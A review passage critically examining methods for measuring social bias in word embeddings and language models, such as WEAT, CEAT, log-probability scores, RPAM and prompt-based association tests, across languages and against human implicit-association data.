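Scores on this test are also reversed in cases that food can't explain. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found a median effect of −0.4 in the next-to-last layer of multilingual BERT, using lists by five American volunteers. The Thai reversal may come from how the model represents isolated words. One could check this by removing the edible insects from the list, or by running the test of instruments and weapons on the same model. If weapons also came out as pleasant, food would not explain the reversal.

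In Turkish, the single-language model showed the usual preferences for flowers and instruments, but DistilmBERT did not. The single-language model looks better in this case because its result was expected, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues prefer the single-language model in Thai because its result was unexpected. The reversed Tagalog result on mathematics was significant only in the single-language model. For Chinese, both kinds of model gave significant effects on Tests 1, 2, 7 and 8.

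The results for Indian languages are mixed as well:

| Language | Finding |
|---|---|
| Bengali | Similar effects in all models |
| Hindi, Marathi | Single-language models highest on Tests 6 and 9, similar to DistilmBERT on the others |
| Punjabi | DistilmBERT higher on most tests |
| Telugu | DistilmBERT usually higher |
| Urdu | DistilmBERT lower than the others |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that single-language models reflect human biases more closely than multilingual ones. Their description of the Indian results doesn't fit this well, since they say DistilmBERT scored equal to or above the single-language models in every language but Urdu. IndicBERT had the lowest scores overall, though it covers only twelve languages and DistilmBERT covers 104, so the number of languages in a model is evidently a poor guide to how much its effects shrink.

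### When two languages agree

*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* reports nearly equal effect sizes for English (0.94) and Hindi (0.93), which may be largely due to the study's design. The Hindi words are translations of the English ones, revised with native speakers, and both sets are embedded with IndicSBERT, a sentence encoder meant to place sentences with the same meaning close together across languages.

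If the encoder aligned Hindi and English perfectly, every Hindi sentence would have the same vector as its English translation, and the two effect sizes would be identical whatever Hindi speakers think about men and women. The agreement is therefore evidence that the encoder aligns the languages well, but it can't show that the stereotypes are equally strong in Hindi and English text.

The researchers also tried another multilingual encoder, LaBSE, and rejected it because it separated male and female stereotypes less clearly. That is understandable, since they wanted to score stories written by language models, but choosing an encoder for its clearer separation also favours a large effect size.

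### Why multilingual models score lower

The low scores may come from real transfer, in which a model carries associations from one language to another. Transfer could change a gender score in either direction. It is unlikely to explain the weak results on Tests 1 and 2, because in the fastText vectors all nine languages lean the same way on the translated lists. Mixing their associations should therefore preserve a shared lean, such as the preference for flowers.

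In *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, Levy, John and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of multilingual training in a more controlled way, though with a different measure. They trained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia in English, Spanish, Italian, Hebrew and Chinese, one language at a time or all five together. One of the multilingual models was trained on no more text in total than a single-language model. They then trained each model further, on examples in one language, to judge whether a text is positive or negative.

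The bias test completed sentences such as "Everyone hates" with different groups, such as Jewish women or Hispanic men, and measured how much the predicted sentiment varied between groups. Multilingual Wikipedia text had no consistent effect on this variation. If mixing languages generally weakened a model's associations, the variation should fall.

Mixing languages in the second stage increased the variation in every case except race in English and Italian. Part of this increase may come from the source of the examples rather than the languages, because the English, Spanish and Chinese examples were Amazon reviews and the others came from elsewhere. When Levy and colleagues used only Amazon reviews, the changes in predicted sentiment were smaller.

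Levy and colleagues also found that the models rated each language's majority religion more positively than other religions: Christianity in English, Spanish and Italian, Judaism in Hebrew, and Buddhism in Chinese. A multilingual model can therefore keep associations that differ between its languages.

Differences in geometry are another possible explanation. Two spaces have the same shape if one can be rotated to match the other exactly, and joint training might distort languages whose spaces have different shapes. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño measured the mismatch between English and each of the other languages, and found that effects tended to be smaller where the mismatch was larger. The correlation on Test 1 was −0.29, which corresponds to about 8% of the variance (they put it at 10%). Word frequency explained almost nothing, as with the single-language vectors.

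Even the 8% may be weak evidence about multilinguality. On their main measure, the mismatch between languages in XLM-R's starting vectors is 0.32 to 0.56, well within the range for the separately trained fastText vectors (0.23 to 0.79). Yet the translated lists produce a clear preference for flowers in fastText and almost none in XLM-R. In Spanish, VecMap without a dictionary raised the mismatch from 0.54 to 1.95, but the translated Test 1 still scored 1.3. A few dominant directions in the language models could still distort the cosines, but this measure wasn't designed to detect them.

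España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño suspect that word splitting is the cause. In a shared vocabulary, the Croatian or Arabic word for "dragonfly" may be split into fragments that also occur in unrelated words. This fits the higher scores of single-language BERT on the translated lists. But XLM-R has a vocabulary more than twice as large as multilingual BERT's for about the same number of languages, and it doesn't score higher. A direct test would compare words that a model keeps whole with words that it splits within the same language.

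When two models are tested on the same word lists, poor lists can't explain a drop in score between them, but they can make it larger. In the fastText vectors trained on nine languages, the original English lists for Test 1 still scored 1.3, the same as in the English-only vectors. The median score of the five American volunteers' lists fell from 0.9 to 0.1. A researcher using only the original lists would conclude that multilingual training does no harm, while one using only the volunteers' lists would conclude that it removes the preference.

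Testing words without sentences probably affects the language models most, because BERT-type models produce poor vectors for isolated words. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño left sentences out to treat all languages alike. On Test 1, their method gave −0.1 in the English BERT's next-to-last layer, whereas CEAT, with natural sentences and the top layer, gave between 0.64 and 0.97. In the Bengali CEAT study, the preference for flowers was almost as strong in the multilingual MuRIL as in the generator trained on Bengali. A multilingual model can thus contain this preference at nearly full strength, even if a test on single words might miss it.

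## Testing probabilities and answers instead of vectors

WEAT, SEAT and CEAT all rely on cosines between vectors. But people who use a language model see only the words it writes, which depend on the probability the model gives each possible next word. The developers of closed models such as GPT-4 also don't publish the vectors. Some researchers have therefore kept WEAT's design but replaced the cosine with word probabilities or the model's answers to a prompt.

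### Filling in a blank

BERT learned language by guessing missing words, so it can give a probability for any word in a blank. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, based a test on this. To measure how strongly BERT associates programmers with men, they start from "He is a programmer" and take three steps:

1. Leave "he" blank and record the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer".
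2. Leave the job blank too and record the probability of "he" in "___ is a ___".
3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the natural logarithm.

For a target word *t* and an attribute word *a*, this gives

$$\operatorname{asc}(t,a)=\log\frac{P(t\mid\text{sentence with }a)}{P(t\mid\text{sentence with }a\text{ left blank})}$$

The bias score of "programmer" is the value for "he" minus the value for "she". The second step corrects for the fact that BERT may prefer "he" whatever the job. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

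| Sentence | P(he) | P(she) | asc, he | asc, she | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ___ is a ___ | 0.30 | 0.10 | | | |
| ___ is a programmer | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 1.10 |
| ___ is a nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.41 | 0.69 | −1.10 |

If a language model gives "he" and "she" the same probability in a sentence about a nurse, but this is double the usual probability only for "she", the test counts the job as female.

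*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), a toolkit for European languages, gives the matching effect size. If *b* is the bias score of an attribute word, then

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}b_a-\operatorname{mean}_{a\in B}b_a}{\operatorname{std\text{-}dev}_{a\in A\cup B}b_a}$$

The formula looks like WEAT's, but it uses the spread across the attribute words instead of the target words, and the permutation test also reshuffles the attribute words. Many of WEAT's target words made the sentences ungrammatical and had very low probabilities, so Kurita and colleagues replaced them with a few general words. "Flower" and "insect" replace the 25 flowers and 25 insects, "black" and "white" replace the names in Test 3, and words like "he" and "women" replace the names in Test 6.

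They compared the new score with WEAT on BERT's top-layer vectors and on GloVe. An asterisk marks significance at the 1% level.

| Test | WEAT, GloVe | WEAT, BERT | Log-probability score, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flowers, insects) | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| 3 (race, pleasant words) | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| 6 (gender, career and family) | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| 7 (gender, mathematics and arts) | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
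| 8 (gender, science and arts) | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

All five WEAT effects that Kurita and colleagues find in BERT are stereotype-congruent, but none is significant, so they conclude that WEAT is not an effective measure for BERT. On Test 3, WEAT's effect is larger than the one from their probability test. It isn't significant because only five of the African American names are in BERT's vocabulary, which leaves ten target words to reshuffle. With so few words, an effect has to reach about 1.5 to be significant at the 1% level, whereas about 0.7 is enough for the probability test, which reshuffles the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words.

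The asterisks on the three gender tests are harder to explain. Those tests have 16 attribute words, so effects of 0.85 to 1.13 should give p-values between about 0.01 and 0.05. Perhaps the calculation counted each word several times, for instance once per template.

Husse and Spitz got much weaker results when they applied the log-probability score to BERT and pooled many samples as in CEAT. On Test 1, the score was 0.09 with template sentences and 0.20 with Reddit comments, while CEAT itself gave 0.97 and 0.72. The choice of target words may be part of the reason, but the log-probability score still isn't reliably more sensitive than cosines. It also can't show whether BERT is more biased than GloVe because, as *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) notes, it doesn't work for static embeddings.

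The correction for prior probability is also imperfect. Kurita and colleagues found that 80.0% of a list of positive character traits were more strongly associated with "he" than with "she", but so were 78.9% of a list of negative traits. This is probably because almost any adjective makes "he" more probable than it is in the sentence with two blanks, since it is hard to think of a stereotype that would produce both results. The effect size removes such a constant shift by subtracting one attribute list from the other, but these percentages don't.

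### German job titles give the answer away

Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, applied the score to an English and a German BERT. They used US employment statistics to choose 20 jobs done almost entirely by women, 20 done almost entirely by men and 20 with a roughly even split. They combined each job with 18 descriptions of people, such as "my mother", in five templates, which made 5,400 sentences per language. The table gives the average association before debiasing.

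| Jobs | English, female words | English, male words | German, female words | German, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

The English scores follow the employment statistics, except that scores for jobs with a gender-balanced workforce lean male. The German scores barely change from one group of jobs to the next.

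Grammatical gender causes this, because the job title in the German sentences always matches the person's gender, as in *Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau* ("my mother, the firefighter"). With *Mutter* left blank, the ending *-frau* still shows that the missing word refers to a woman. Leaving the job blank as well removes that clue, so the person word is more probable with the matching title than without it, whatever the job is. An association of 2.1 means the probability rises about eightfold, and 1.4 means about fourfold. The effect is smaller for men, probably because masculine titles are also the general form.

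A shift that is the same for all jobs could in principle be subtracted. In English, the gap between female and male words is 1.18 for women's jobs and −0.99 for men's jobs, a difference of 2.17. In German, the gaps are 0.71 and 0.68, a difference of 0.03. This doesn't show that the German model has no stereotypes about work, because once the ending indicates the person's gender, the job itself has little further effect on the gap.

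Bartl and colleagues conclude that the method is unsuitable for German. That is right for job titles but may be too broad for other tests, because German adjectives after "is" don't change with gender. The adjective in a sentence like "the person is honest" therefore doesn't indicate gender, whereas many adjectives in Spanish or Italian would.

### Sharing out the probability

Most newer language models predict the next word and don't fill blanks. For these models Hodel and colleagues designed the Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM). It puts a target word such as "rose" into a template that begins "These words are associated:" and breaks off where the second word should come. The model gives every possible next word *v* a score *z*. RPAM turns the scores of the attribute words into probabilities that add up to 1 within the test:

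$$p(v,t)=\frac{e^{z(v,t)}}{\sum_{u\in A\cup B}e^{z(u,t)}}$$

WEAT's formulas then run as usual, with *p* in place of the cosine. Unlike the log-probability score, RPAM keeps the full target lists.

Suppose that after "rose" the model gives "love" a probability of 0.004, "peace" 0.002, and "vomit" and "agony" 0.001 each. RPAM divides each probability by their total, 0.008, which gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The association score of "rose" is the mean for the two pleasant words minus the mean for the two unpleasant ones, or 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25. If all four words are a tenth as likely after "petunia", its score is still 0.25. Without the normalisation, the score of "petunia" would be a tenth of the score of "rose".

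With GPT-2, normalisation raised the correlation between RPAM's pleasantness scores and human ratings of the same words from −0.37 to 0.79 with one template and from 0.02 to 0.85 with another. Hodel and colleagues describe the version without normalisation as similar to the score of Kurita and colleagues. The comparison is unfair because the older score has its own correction for words that are likely in any context.

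RPAM has no such correction for the attribute words. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a target's association score depends only on how much of the total goes to each attribute list. A few common words, such as "family" and "business" in Test 6, can account for most of that total, so the other words on the lists hardly affect the score.

All ten WEAT tests showed stereotype-congruent effects in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct. Hodel and colleagues report this as a perfect F1 score, a measure that combines missed effects and false alarms, and compare it with 0.82 for the best earlier method on GPT-2, which corresponds to finding seven of the ten effects. But all ten tests have a positive effect as the expected answer, so false alarms are impossible, and a method that always returned a positive number would also score 1.0. Tossing a coin would score about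 0.67, not the 0.5 that the paper states. A better check would include tests where no effect is expected, for example flowers split at random into two lists.

The GPT-2 result is also not fully independent, because Hodel and colleagues chose the template wording by trying variations on GPT-2 and comparing the results with human ratings and with the WEAT tests themselves. The result also held for the two Mistral models, which are the fairer test.

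Hodel and colleagues also compared RPAM scores with what a model writes. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to rate the pleasantness of 399 words from one to five, and got a usable answer for 398. These ratings correlated strongly, at 0.73, with RPAM scores from the same model, but even more strongly, at 0.89, with ratings that American students gave in the 1980s. The students' ratings therefore predicted Mistral's answers better than RPAM did. The words are mostly non-social, so the result provides little evidence about how the model would treat people with different names.

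All these tests are in English. Hodel and colleagues expect RPAM to be relatively straightforward to extend to other languages because it needs only two prompts. The word lists would still need translating, and word splitting would become a bigger problem. When a model splits a word, RPAM has to estimate the word's probability from its parts. GPT-2 splits only 5% of the English test words, but in Turkish or Bengali this estimate could affect much of the list. RPAM also needs access to a model's probabilities, which rules out closed models such as GPT-4.

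### Asking the model to sort words

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, needed only the model's answers. Their prompt gives a shuffled list of attribute words and asks the model to write one of two words, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. If *s*<sub>a</sub> is Julia, *s*<sub>b</sub> is Ben, *X*<sub>a</sub> holds wedding words and *X*<sub>b</sub> office words, the score is

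$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)}+\frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)}-1$$

where *N* counts the words from a list that the model pairs with a name. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias.

In one answer, GPT-4 assigned five of seven science subjects to "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects to "girl". The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. (The article says GPT-4 is "250% more likely" to associate science with boys. Five to two is 2.5 times as likely, or 150% more.)

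The article's example doesn't follow its formula. If Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, the example's score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. But the formula divides by the number of words each name received, four for Julia and ten for Ben, which gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The two methods agree when both names receive the same number of words. If Ben receives every word, the formula divides by zero, while the example's method gives 0.

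Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 different prompts on eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama 2. They report consistent bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, but none for Asian and Hispanic names. The models never refused the task. GPT-4 had seemed unbiased on an existing benchmark, where it correctly answered 98% of ambiguous questions about social groups with "not enough info".

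Race gave the strongest effects, but mainly when the prompt used the words "black" and "white". The bias was smaller with names of African origin. "Black" also occurs in phrases like "black mood" and "black magic", so some of the larger effect may be unrelated to people.

A high score also doesn't necessarily mean a strong association, because the prompt requires a choice for every word. A model that gives "Ben" a 51% probability for every office word and "Julia" a 51% probability for every wedding word will score 1 if it always gives its most likely answer.

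GPT-4 doesn't provide vectors, so Bai and colleagues compared its scores with embedding-based WEAT scores from two separate OpenAI embedding models. The correlation was 0.36 for single prompts and 0.72 for averages per stereotype. Because the vectors come from other models, the correlation shows that OpenAI's models share stereotypes, but not that both methods measure the same thing in GPT-4.

They also asked GPT-4 to make related decisions, such as which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. A one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its decision could have followed from the list it had just written.

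### The same model with and without reasoning

How a model produces its answer can change the score drastically. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the prompt test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
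| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop. The Claude row is more convincing because it compares one model with reasoning switched on and off. The model's stored associations were the same in both conditions, yet its score fell by more than two thirds with reasoning on.

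Apsel and Jones found no such drop for non-social words like "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in themselves but tend to occur in bad or good contexts. So reasoning doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. It probably lets some models detect a stereotype and avoid it.

Training can also raise the score. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that alignment, the training meant to make models follow human values, increases stereotyping in word association tasks, even though aligned models appear unbiased when asked directly.

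### What is left of WEAT

All three new tests keep WEAT's basic comparison of two groups with two sets of attributes. They differ in almost everything else:

| Test | Replaces the cosine with | Target words | Score divided by | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | | Full lists | Spread of the target words | −2 to 2 |
| Log-probability score | Change in a target word's probability | A few general words | Spread of the attribute words | −2 to 2 |
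| RPAM | Share of probability among attribute words | Full lists | Spread of the target words | −2 to 2 |
| Prompt test | The model's choice between two words | One word per group in each prompt | Number of words | −1 to 1 |

A score of 0.8 therefore means something different in each row. In the prompt test, it means that the model assigned 90% of the words according to the stereotype, if both lists are equally long. In the other three, it measures how large the difference is compared with the variation between words, and each test calculates that variation differently.

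### Five languages, one translation program

Prompts are easy to translate. In *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, Liang and Mahmoud (2025) ran the test of Bai and colleagues on GPT-4 in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish. Age bias was above 0.75 in every language, and race bias was above 0.4. In French, gender bias and religion bias were both below 0.1.

Liang and Mahmoud conclude that GPT-4 is less biased in Chinese and English than in Arabic and Spanish. Their word association results contradict this for English, which scored high for bias in every category. English looked less biased only on a benchmark of direct questions.

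The high scores in English are consistent with translation damaging the word lists. Liang and Mahmoud translated everything with the program DeepL, and they acknowledge that it may have shifted meanings. Grammatical gender could also affect the scores. In French, *carrière* ("career") and *entreprise* ("company") are feminine, while *mariage* ("marriage") and *parents* are masculine. If this influenced GPT-4's choice between a man's and a woman's name, it would work against the stereotype and lower the French gender score. Testing answers instead of vectors therefore doesn't remove the problems of translated lists.

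### Dutch street language

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) used a local stereotype instead of a translated one. Straattaal ("street language") is a way of speaking Dutch, associated with young people in cities, that borrows words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. Examples include *doekoe* ("money") and *osso* ("house"). The study tested whether people and models associate such words with migrants.

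Eighty-three Dutch speakers took an Implicit Association Test with six Straattaal words, their standard Dutch equivalents, and names such as Samira and Martijn. The average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, which indicates a strong association between Straattaal and the names of migrants. They also rated both varieties on a 100-point scale from "without" to "with migration background" and placed Straattaal 45 points higher than standard Dutch.

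Seven models completed the same rating task and the prompt test with 75 word pairs. The first row of the table shows results for people, including a separate group of 40 who took a version of the prompt test.

| | Prompt test | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 44 |
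| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −18 |

All seven prompt-test scores are significant at p < 0.001, even Qwen's score of 0.05, because each model gave more than a thousand responses. The scores combine several kinds of prompt, including some that named Straattaal and the two groups outright, which raised the score by 0.36 on average.

A high score here partly reflects the fact that Straattaal developed among migrants and their children in the Netherlands. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that the large closed models score highest partly because they are better at Straattaal. However, the scores fell slightly (by 0.08) when the researchers counted only the Straattaal words that a model could explain, so the association doesn't depend on guesses about unknown words.

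The models reproduced people's association of Straattaal with migrants more fully than their dislike of it. People rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively than standard Dutch, while the models rated it only about 10 points more negatively on average. However, a third of the prompts told the models to answer as a Straattaal speaker, which made the ratings much more positive. For prompts with no assigned role, the published differences imply an average gap of about 25 points.

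The human version of the prompt test casts doubt on calling this method "implicit", as Bai and colleagues and many others do. In 100 of 160 completed tests, people gave every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard Dutch word to the other name. They had apparently noticed the two kinds of words and applied a rule. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that the test is indirect, because it doesn't ask about attitudes openly, but that it doesn't capture people's automatic reactions.

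In the models, the prompt test and the ratings correlated at 0.58 when the prompts didn't name the groups. In people, the Implicit Association Test and the ratings correlated at only 0.19. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that models may lack the human distinction between automatic and deliberate responses. But the two correlations are hard to compare. The human correlation describes differences between 83 individuals. The model correlation describes seven models in three roles each, and a single model that scores low on both tasks, like Qwen, can raise it considerably.

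## Comparison with people and with system behaviour

Nobody can look up the true strength of an association in a language or a model, so researchers have to check WEAT scores indirectly. If a score means the same everywhere, different measures of one model should agree, speakers of languages with high scores should have strong associations, and models with high scores should treat people less equally.

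### Similar scores for BERT

At first sight, the published results for BERT on Test 1 (flowers and insects) agree quite well. May and colleagues got 0.22 with single words but 0.62 with template sentences. Kurita and colleagues got 0.67 with WEAT, and Guo and Caliskan got 0.64 with a fixed set of Reddit sentences. The agreement disappears on other tests (an asterisk marks significance at the 1% level):

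| Test | SEAT, template sentences | WEAT on word vectors from templates | CEAT, fixed sentences | CEAT, random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flowers, insects) | 0.62* | 0.67 | 0.64* | 0.97* |
| 3 (racial names, pleasant words) | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.31* | 0.44* |
| 6 (gender, career and family) | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.41* | 0.92* |

The three studies measured different things. May and colleagues used the large version of BERT and the vector of the marker at the start of each sentence. Guo and Caliskan used a 12-layer version and the vector for the last piece of each test word. Kurita and colleagues put a target and an attribute word into one template, masked one of them and computed the vector of the other. They also dropped target words that weren't in BERT's vocabulary. Given these differences, it is probably a coincidence that the Test 1 scores are as close as 0.62 to 0.67. In CEAT, using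 a different sample of sentences can move the score from 0.64 to 0.97.

The three scores also differ widely in statistical significance. The 0.67 is not significant, the 0.62 remains significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, and the 0.64 has a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The significance differs because the sample size is the number of words in the first study, the number of template copies of words in the second, and the number of random draws in the third. Comparing models by their number of significant biases is therefore partly a comparison of sample sizes.

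Guo and Caliskan regard the template results of Tan and Celis as individual samples from the distribution that CEAT measures, so they see no conflict between those results and CEAT. This is hard to disprove for GPT-2, because its scores vary so much between samples that almost any result would fit the distribution.

### Four methods under the same conditions

Husse and Spitz removed many of these differences by running four methods on the same models with the same word lists. The methods were CEAT, the log-probability score, SEAT with sentence vectors, and the version by Tan and Celis that uses the word's own vector. The eight tests were Tests 1, 3, 6 and 9, one on gender and occupations, one on disability, and two that combine race and gender.

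For BERT on Test 1, their SEAT score is 0.93. May and colleagues published a score of 0.62, but they give the original score as 0.30. Because they obtained the full results from one of SEAT's creators, the 0.30 presumably comes from a different version of BERT. If so, changing the version halves the score even with the same method and words.

The log-probability score was even less stable. Kurita and colleagues had reported 0.87 on Test 1. Husse and Spitz got 0.41 when they converted the attribute words to adjectives and removed those that couldn't be converted, 0.63 when they kept the nouns, and 0.09 with the full lists of flowers and insects. The full lists included some rare words whose probabilities were too low for the computer to represent.

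The next table shows how strongly the three cosine-based methods correlate across the eight tests.

| Methods compared | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence vectors and word vectors | 0.84 | −0.44 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Sentence vectors and CEAT | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Word vectors and CEAT | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

The log-probability score, which they could compute only for BERT, correlated at 0.23 with sentence vectors, −0.14 with word vectors and −0.12 with CEAT.

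With eight data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and only seven of the 15 correlations between the cosine methods do. Husse and Spitz are therefore generous in describing these correlations as relatively consistent and positive.

The negative correlation for BERT is no more reliable. It comes from the two tests that combine race and gender, where BERT scores about −0.5 with sentence vectors and about 1.4 with word vectors. Without them, the correlation in the published scores is 0.43 instead of −0.44. The two tests use the same names and many of the same attribute words, so they are almost a single observation.

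Even a perfect correlation here would only mean that two methods put the tests in the same order within one model. Comparing models requires a different check, which is whether the methods put the models in the same order on one test. The published scores make this possible:

| Model | Test 1: sentence / word / CEAT | Test 3: sentence / word / CEAT |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 1.18 / 1.24 / 1.32 | 0.37 / 0.58 / 0.46 |
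| BERT | 0.93 / 1.08 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.81 / 0.20 |
| GPT-2 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.10 | 0.38 / 1.24 / 0.25 |
| OPT | 1.37 / 1.26 / 0.70 | −0.18 / −0.21 / 0.21 |
| BLOOM | 0.68 / 0.16 / 0.08 | −0.29 / 0.25 / −0.04 |

On Test 1, which uses the relatively harmless example of flowers and insects, all three methods rank ELMo, BERT and OPT as more biased than GPT-2 and BLOOM. On Test 3, which concerns race, the methods disagree about which model is most biased. It is BERT according to sentence vectors, GPT-2 according to word vectors and ELMo according to CEAT.

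Even repeating the same method did not always give the same result. With word vectors, GPT-2's score on Test 9 (mental and physical disease) was 0.77 in the original study and −0.90 in the rerun. Husse and Spitz can only attribute the gap to different templates or a different version of the model.

They recommend word vectors over sentence vectors. For gender, they prefer general terms like "woman" to names, which also carry information about age and ethnicity, but for race they found names more effective. They found no apparent difference between using the first piece of a split word, the last piece or the average. That finding may hold only for English, where most test words are common enough to stay whole. In WEATHub, the same choice changed results in Tagalog and Chinese.

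In a similar comparison, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) found that many bias measures for BERT-type models are incompatible with one another and depend heavily on the templates, word lists and choice of vectors. It drew the harsher conclusion that researchers should avoid embedding-based measures and instead test how models perform on tasks.

### Gender in 25 languages

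Agreement with human data is better evidence than agreement between two measures, which can result from a shared flaw. In the largest such comparison across languages, Lewis and Lupyan (2020) used the results of 657,335 people in 39 countries who took an online Implicit Association Test on gender, career and family between 2005 and 2016.

The researchers first checked the vectors against English speakers' ratings of how feminine or masculine 4,671 English words are. They compared each word's rating with how much closer its vector was to female words than to male words. The correlation was 0.63 for vectors trained on film and television subtitles and 0.59 for vectors trained on Wikipedia. Few other languages have been checked this way.

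For the main comparison, native speakers translated eight career words, eight family words and 16 gender words, except for the Filipino list, which came from dictionaries. Lewis and Lupyan replaced the names in the original test with words like "man" and "woman", which avoids the problem of American names in XWEAT's version of Test 6. Where an attribute word has masculine and feminine forms, such as Spanish *niños* and *niñas* for "children", they compared each gender word with the form of the same gender.

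They then adjusted each person's test score for age, gender and the order of the tasks, and averaged the scores by country. Countries where the dominant language had a stronger association between men and careers also had people with a stronger implicit association:

| Vectors | Languages | Correlation with implicit test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 25 | 0.48 | 0.11 to 0.74 |
| Subtitles | 20 | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

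This correlation is evidence that scores from different languages have something in common. There would be no correlation if the scores reflected only translation errors and differences between corpora. But 0.48 is too low to compare two particular languages reliably. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the language with the higher text score will also have the higher implicit score in about two out of three pairs, compared with one out of two by guessing.

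Which languages appear most stereotyped also depends considerably on the kind of text the vectors come from, even when the words and languages are the same. The estimates from Wikipedia and subtitles correlate at only 0.51 across languages, although Lewis and Lupyan call them similar because their averages are practically equal.

### Explanations for the correlation

Something other than language could produce the link between the word vectors and the implicit test. Countries with older populations have stronger implicit associations, even after adjusting for each participant's own age. Across languages, median age correlates more strongly with implicit associations (0.61) than the word vectors do, but it is only weakly related to the Wikipedia scores (0.25). Combining the three published correlations gives a partial correlation of about 0.43 between the vectors and the implicit test with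 median age held constant, so age explains little of the link.

Relatedness between languages is a bigger worry. The sample includes Danish, Swedish and Norwegian, as well as five Romance languages. Speakers of these related languages share much of their history and culture, so the 25 languages are not independent observations and the published intervals are too narrow.

Lewis and Lupyan also found no significant difference in implicit test scores between speakers of the 12 languages with grammatical gender and speakers of the other 13. The share of job titles with separate male and female forms, like "waiter" and "waitress", had a correlation of 0.57 with the scores and predicted them better than the career and family vectors did. With Wikipedia vectors, the two measures together explained 45% of the variation in scores.

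Lewis and Lupyan see this as a hint that language influences attitudes, because job titles change slowly and don't depend on what people write about. Geography could also explain it, since gendered titles are common in Spanish, Polish and Romanian but rare in Turkish, Indonesian and Malay.

Participants also rated how strongly they associated career and family with men and women, but these explicit ratings did not correlate significantly with either the subtitle vectors (−0.08) or the Wikipedia vectors (0.34). The subtitle vectors did predict the percentage of women among science and technology graduates (−0.55), but the Wikipedia vectors did not (−0.19). A language's score may therefore be valid for one human measure but not for another.

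### The limits of country averages

Scores vary much less between countries than between people. The adjusted country averages have a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with about 0.36 for individual scores. A person's country, let alone its language, is therefore almost no help in predicting their result.

Correlations between countries can also be much larger than the matching correlations between people. Older participants had only slightly stronger associations than younger ones (r = 0.06), but the correlation between the age of a country's population and the strength of its associations was much higher (r = 0.64). The correlation between language and implicit scores therefore can't show that an individual who reads more stereotyped text will absorb more of the stereotype.

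The sample was not representative either. Everyone took the test in English, including people in Turkey and Japan. Lewis and Lupyan argue that testing in English makes a link with the local language harder to find, which is true if it only adds noise. But the people who take an English test on an American website may differ from their compatriots more in some countries than in others. The study also assigned each country its most widely spoken language, so it used Hindi for all of India.

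A second analysis, by Lewis and Lupyan, avoids most of these problems. They compared British and American English on 31 implicit tests, on topics from "rich and poor" to "winter and summer", after registering their hypothesis in advance. Where American text had a stronger association than British text, American participants tended to as well. The correlation across the 31 tests was modest, at about 0.3. Because neither the tests nor the word lists needed translating, the result supports comparisons between texts in one language more than comparisons between languages.

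### Tweets from 99 countries

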